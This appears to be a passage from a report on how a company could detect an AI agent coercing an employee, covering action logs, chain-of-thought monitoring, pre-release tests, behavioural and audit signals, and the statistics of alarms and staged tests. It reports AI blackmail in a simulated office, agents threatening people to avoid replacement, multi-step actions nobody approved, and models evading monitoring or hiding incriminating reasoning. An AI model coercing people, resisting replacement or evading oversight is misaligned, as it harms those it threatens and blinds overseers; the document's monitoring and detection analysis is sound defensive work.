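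Paul Dedinsky, who led the domestic violence unit, said that in felony cases where prosecutors could find the defendant's calls, they found crimes that led to charges 80 to 90 percent of the time. That rate can't be applied to all defendants, because the office chose cases where it already suspected pressure, such as those with reluctant victims or a history of dismissed charges. The police also knew about the original assault, while the manager's company has no earlier complaint it can use to decide where to look.

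An automated message warned both people that each call was being recorded, and many defendants incriminated themselves anyway. But pressure doesn't always sound like a threat. Ohio State University's *Jailhouse Phone Calls Reveal Why Domestic Violence Victims Recant* (2011) describes a study of 17 couples in Washington state in which every woman had withdrawn her accusation. The study's lead author told Medical Xpress (2011) that the men played down what they had done and sought sympathy rather than threatening the women. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a search for threatening words would have missed those appeals. A reviewer should therefore also ask what the agent is trying to get someone to do.

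### What a company can look at

A company has several kinds of record to choose from. The table starts with those closest to the threat.

| Signal | What it might show in the manager's case | Who should hold the records | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool use | The threat, and the agent opening her medical letters | A security team, in a copy the agent can't alter | High, because reviewers may see the letters |
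| Written reasoning | A plan to use the letters against her | The developer, with access for outside examiners | High, because the reasoning may repeat details of her illness |
| Tests before release | Whether the same model threatens a fictional manager | The developer and an independent tester | Almost none |
| Changes in her behaviour | Approval of requests she used to reject | Security or finance staff outside her own department | Moderate, because the company has to monitor an employee |
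| Audits of outcomes | A payment without the usual checks, or access the agent doesn't need | An auditor | Low, because accounts rarely mention anyone's health |

### Messages and tool use

The agent's log would contain its message to the manager and its tool use, such as opening a file or sending an email. A reviewer needs both because the agent might open a medical letter, ask the manager for a private word and then resubmit a request she had rejected, and each step could look innocent on its own.

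OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

That monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can tell the model to carry on if the alarm seems false. This makes sense when the user is a researcher whose agent has strayed from its task. The manager, however, would be under orders to dismiss the alert. Alerts about possible coercion should therefore go to somebody else, so that the company doesn't again depend on her after the monitor has found the threat without her.

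Large-scale review is feasible. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations by having one AI model screen out those with little relevance and a stronger one rate the rest. The screening kept almost 90 percent of the conversations that mattered. If a company used a similar system and its second stage caught 90 percent of the threats that reached it, the system would find about 81 percent of all threats.

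Their system would need several changes before it could look for coercion:

- The screening removed purely technical tool use, a category that might include much of an email agent's work.
- It examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't connect a threat in May with an approval in July.
- It protected privacy by summarising groups of conversations. A summary could reveal that threats occur, but a company that wants to help the manager must be able to trace the threat to her office.

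Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to say so. A coerced user has even less reason to tell the agent how she feels. A detector for coercion should therefore examine what the agent wrote and did, not how the victim reacted.

Milwaukee's arrangements suggest ways to limit the loss of privacy. The sheriff's office held the recordings, and prosecutors had to request them in writing. The jail also did not record prisoners' calls to their lawyers once it had checked the lawyers' numbers. A company could similarly have different people store and read the agent's logs.

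### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The reasoning can reveal a threat that a model's message disguises. When Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote its veiled email in Anthropic's simulated office, it wrote in its reasoning that the email implied knowledge of the affair while avoiding an explicit threat.

How long developers can rely on a model's chain of thought is uncertain. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring it alongside other safeguards, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported an encouraging finding that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought.

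By September, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI pushed it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so it may behave better but be harder to check. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It bases this on two measures that it calls imperfect: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it controls what it writes.

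*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the AI's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A veiled threat to the manager could be such a case.

Reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by AISI in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another. The reviewing model missed 19 percent of them when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the increase, and other researchers have found that reasoning helps a monitor catch problems. Even so, a company would be unwise to replace a review of actions with one that includes reasoning. Running both reviews and following up alarms from either would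 have missed at most 19 percent of those records, though with more false alarms.

The developer usually controls who can read the reasoning, which can weaken outside checks. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full text only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

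### Tests before release

Before an agent gets access to anyone's mail, a test can reveal that its model is willing to threaten people. If the model blackmails a fictional executive in the test, a company can choose another model or give this one less access. The test doesn't use employees' private messages, but it can't show whether a particular agent has threatened a particular person.

A good test result is harder to interpret than a bad one. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI found out only by watching the model at work. Models also write that they might be in an evaluation more often during tests than during real tasks. Exame cites an OpenAI study of six models in which this happened in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These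 figures don't show that suspecting a test changed what the models did, but they are a reason to keep monitoring an agent that has passed.

### Changes in the victim's behaviour

The manager can stay silent about the threat, but complying with it changes what she does. She might approve requests she used to reject, reverse a decision without a new reason or pay a supplier her office has never used.

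Banks look for similar signs. In September 2025, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, sent them a notice about financially motivated sextortion (FinCEN, 2025). Offenders typically pose as a possible friend or partner to obtain sexual images, then demand money. The FBI received nearly 55,000 reports of sextortion and extortion in 2024, 59 percent more than the year before, according to FinCEN's announcement. A bank can notice a case that nobody reported to the FBI, because the victim's payment may go through the bank.

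The notice lists warning signs such as:

- a series of small, round payments to someone the customer has never paid before, who quickly moves the money on
- unusual purchases of several gift cards
- late-night payments with descriptions such as "please stop".

Looking only for large sums would miss many victims. Payments from minors are often between $10 and $50, and those from adults between $500 and $2,500. Payment descriptions are unreliable too, because offenders increasingly tell victims to write something harmless. FinCEN says that no single sign is decisive and asks banks to consider the customer's history and whether several signs occur together. It drew the signs from bank reports, public sources and police information, not from a trial that measured how many cases they catch.

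The manager's company could compare her approvals with her own past decisions in the same way. Many changes would have innocent causes, such as a new budget or growing trust in the agent. If the threats began in the agent's first week, the company would need a baseline of approvals from before the agent arrived. A manager who had always approved everything would show no change.

The words people use to explain themselves can also be a signal. A victim liaison in the Milwaukee police listened for legal phrases that neither she nor the prosecutor had used, since the victim might have picked them up from the defendant. She would then suggest that prosecutors check the defendant's calls. A company might similarly notice that the manager's reasons for an approval repeat the agent's wording, and then open the agent's log. Such wording only suggests where to look, and it would be unfair to treat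 it as proof.

It could even make her look guilty. FinCEN warns that offenders sometimes force victims to pass on other people's money, which makes a victim's account look like a money launderer's. An investigator who saw the manager approve several irregular payments could easily mistake her for the agent's accomplice.

### Audits of outcomes

An auditor would examine what happened after the approvals. He might draw 50 payments at random and check whether each had competing quotes and whether the goods arrived. He could also check whether the agent has used the extra access it obtained and whether its work required that access.

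Such an audit doesn't depend on how the agent worded its messages, so it can find cases where the threat was too veiled for a text detector. It also needs little private information. But it comes after the damage, and fraud or carelessness could produce the same irregular payment. It also misses coercion whose result looks ordinary, such as a company keeping its existing software because the agent threatened the manager to avoid being replaced.

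### Most alarms will be false

Threats are probably rare, so even an accurate detector will flag more harmless conversations than coercive ones. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations were coercive, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the others would flag 90 coercive conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Coercive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
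| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 998,900 | about 998,910 |

Only about 8 percent of the alarms are real. If there were 10 coercive conversations instead of 100, the detector would catch 9 of them and still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent would be real. A company should therefore not suspend an employee, or conclude that an agent is dangerous, because of an alarm alone.

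The alarms are still useful. Reading the 1,090 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 182 hours, compared with about 167,000 hours for the full million. The absence of an alarm also lowers the chance that a conversation is coercive from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000, provided the detector catches silencing threats as well as it catches others.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of the real cases flagged by the first check and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms. The company is left with 81 real cases and about 10 false ones, but it has missed 19 of the original 100 real cases. The second check helps this much only if the two checks make different mistakes, so it should be done by a person or a model from another family.

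The company could also concentrate on the agents best placed to threaten someone. Suppose 50,000 of the conversations involve agents that can read private mail and send messages, and that these include 90 of the 100 coercive ones. The same detector would find 81 of those 90 and raise only about 50 false alarms. The search would miss the ten coercive conversations that involve other agents, so the company should still check those agents at random.

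### Following up an alarm without exposing the victim

The reviewer should first read a copy of the log that the agent can't see. At this stage, he has no reason to contact the manager, her boss or the agent. An email asking the manager whether she is all right would go to the mailbox the agent reads.

If the company reviews every alarm the same way and mixes in random checks, false alarms give the manager more plausible deniability, because most reviews will concern people who have nothing to report.

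If the reviewer finds a threat, he should check where the letters have gone before anyone confronts or disconnects the agent. The tool-use log may show whether the agent sent copies outside the company or arranged for their release. If it did neither, the company can cut off the agent's access in this and other offices. If copies exist elsewhere, the company may have to choose between waiting while it tries to remove them and acting at once to protect other users. A complete log helps the company make that choice but doesn't remove the risk to the manager.

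Someone should then call her privately and begin by telling her what the company already knows, so that she doesn't have to reveal the threat or decide whether to break her silence. The caller should also explain what can stay confidential. In Milwaukee, the police liaison told victims from the start that she had to report violations of no-contact orders to prosecutors, even if the victim asked her not to.

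Acting without a victim's consent can harm her. Victims in Milwaukee could lose income or housing when a partner went to jail. Some advocates also feared that prosecutors would use recorded calls against reluctant victims if the calls revealed drug use or a willingness to lie in court. Some defence lawyers thought a case should end when the victim withdrew her accusation. Prosecutors replied that ignoring recorded intimidation would be the greater injustice.

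The manager's company has a strong reason to stop the agent whatever she prefers, because the agent may be threatening others. It has much less reason to make her give evidence or to keep her medical details in the case file. It should also promise all employees in advance that it won't punish them for approvals they gave under threat. Otherwise, a manager who has approved irregular payments would have reason to fear both the agent and her employer's review of the logs.

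### Testing with staged cases

A company can estimate how many threats its review misses by inserting invented threats into a copy of its message logs and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can't learn this from the number of real threats it finds. No employee needs to receive the invented threats. The test should cover the whole process, including whether a person reads the alarm and takes the right next step.

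Suppose the review catches all 30 staged cases. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰, which is 5 percent when *m* is about 9.5 percent. A perfect score is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Staged cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
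|---|---|
| 15 | about 18% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | about 5% |
| 299 | about 1% |

If the review missed one of the 30, the limit would rise to about 15 percent.

These limits apply only to threats like the staged ones. Suppose 15 of the 30 were open threats and 15 were hints that only the recipient would understand. Even if the detector caught all 30, its miss rate for hints could still be as high as 18 percent. If the company had staged no hints, it would have learned nothing about how often the detector misses them. Someone who knows the office but didn't build the detector should write the staged threats.

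A company can also test against past incidents. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time using the new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. Replays are more realistic than invented cases, but they cover only incidents someone has already discovered, so if an earlier monitor missed every veiled threat, the replays will contain none.

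The company should also test the false-alarm rate, using harmless messages that resemble threats, such as a blunt reminder about a deadline. By the same shortcut, it would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no alarms to support a claimed rate of 0.1 percent.

### Estimating the total from two lists

If a company finds threats in two ways, the overlap between the two lists can help it estimate how many it has missed. Suppose there are 100 real cases. Half of the victims are too frightened to complain, and 20 percent of the others complain. Separately, a review of the agents' logs finds 40 percent of all cases.

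| | Silenced victims | Other victims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by complaints | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Found by log review | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On both lists | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The company doesn't know the first row, but it knows that the review found 4 of the 10 cases that led to complaints. This suggests that the review finds 40 percent of all cases. The review found 40 cases, so the estimated total is 40 × 10 / 4, or 100. The estimate is correct even though no silenced victim complained.

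The estimate works because the log review is equally good at finding silenced and other victims. Suppose the review finds only 10 percent of the silenced cases, perhaps because agents that demand silence also word their threats more carefully. It then finds 5 silenced cases and 20 others, 25 in all. The overlap is still 4, so the company sees nothing wrong, but its estimate falls to 25 × 10 / 4, or about 63. If the review found no silenced cases, the estimate would be 50 and would leave out the silenced half.

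One of the two sources must therefore be equally likely to detect a case whether or not the victim stays silent. Combining complaints with a staff survey wouldn't work if the same people were afraid to answer both. The two lists must also be independent. If every complaint led the company to open the relevant log and add the case to the review's list, that list would grow to 46 and the overlap to 10, so the estimate would fall from 100 to 46. Unconfirmed alarms make the estimate too high. If the review's list included 40 false alarms in addition to its original 40 cases, the estimate would rise from 100 to 200.

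Small numbers also make the result unstable. With an overlap of 3 instead of 4, the estimate would be 133, and with 5 it would be 80.

The company could test whether a demand for secrecy makes a threat harder for the log review to catch. It could stage pairs of threats, one with the demand and one without, and compare how many of each the review catches. The threats that demand secrecy should be worded as carefully as a real silencing threat might be.

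If the rates differ, the company can correct for each kind of case separately. Piquero and Wheeler (2024), in *Toward a Better Estimate of Domestic Violence in America*, correct police records of serious domestic assaults this way. They estimate how likely victims of different ages and backgrounds are to report, then weight each recorded incident accordingly. On average, victims reported about 70 percent of incidents, and the correction raised the totals for 20 cities by 29 to 53 percent. Because the reporting rates come from a national crime survey, the method can't account for victims who also hid the assault from the interviewer.

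A company can measure its detection rates with staged cases, which don't depend on victims' reports. Suppose the tests in the example show that the review catches 10 percent of threats that demand silence and 40 percent of the others. Dividing the 5 silenced cases it found by 0.10 gives 50, and dividing the other 20 by 0.40 gives another 50, so the estimate is back to 100. With only 5 silenced cases, chance alone could easily move that half of the estimate by 20 or more in either direction.
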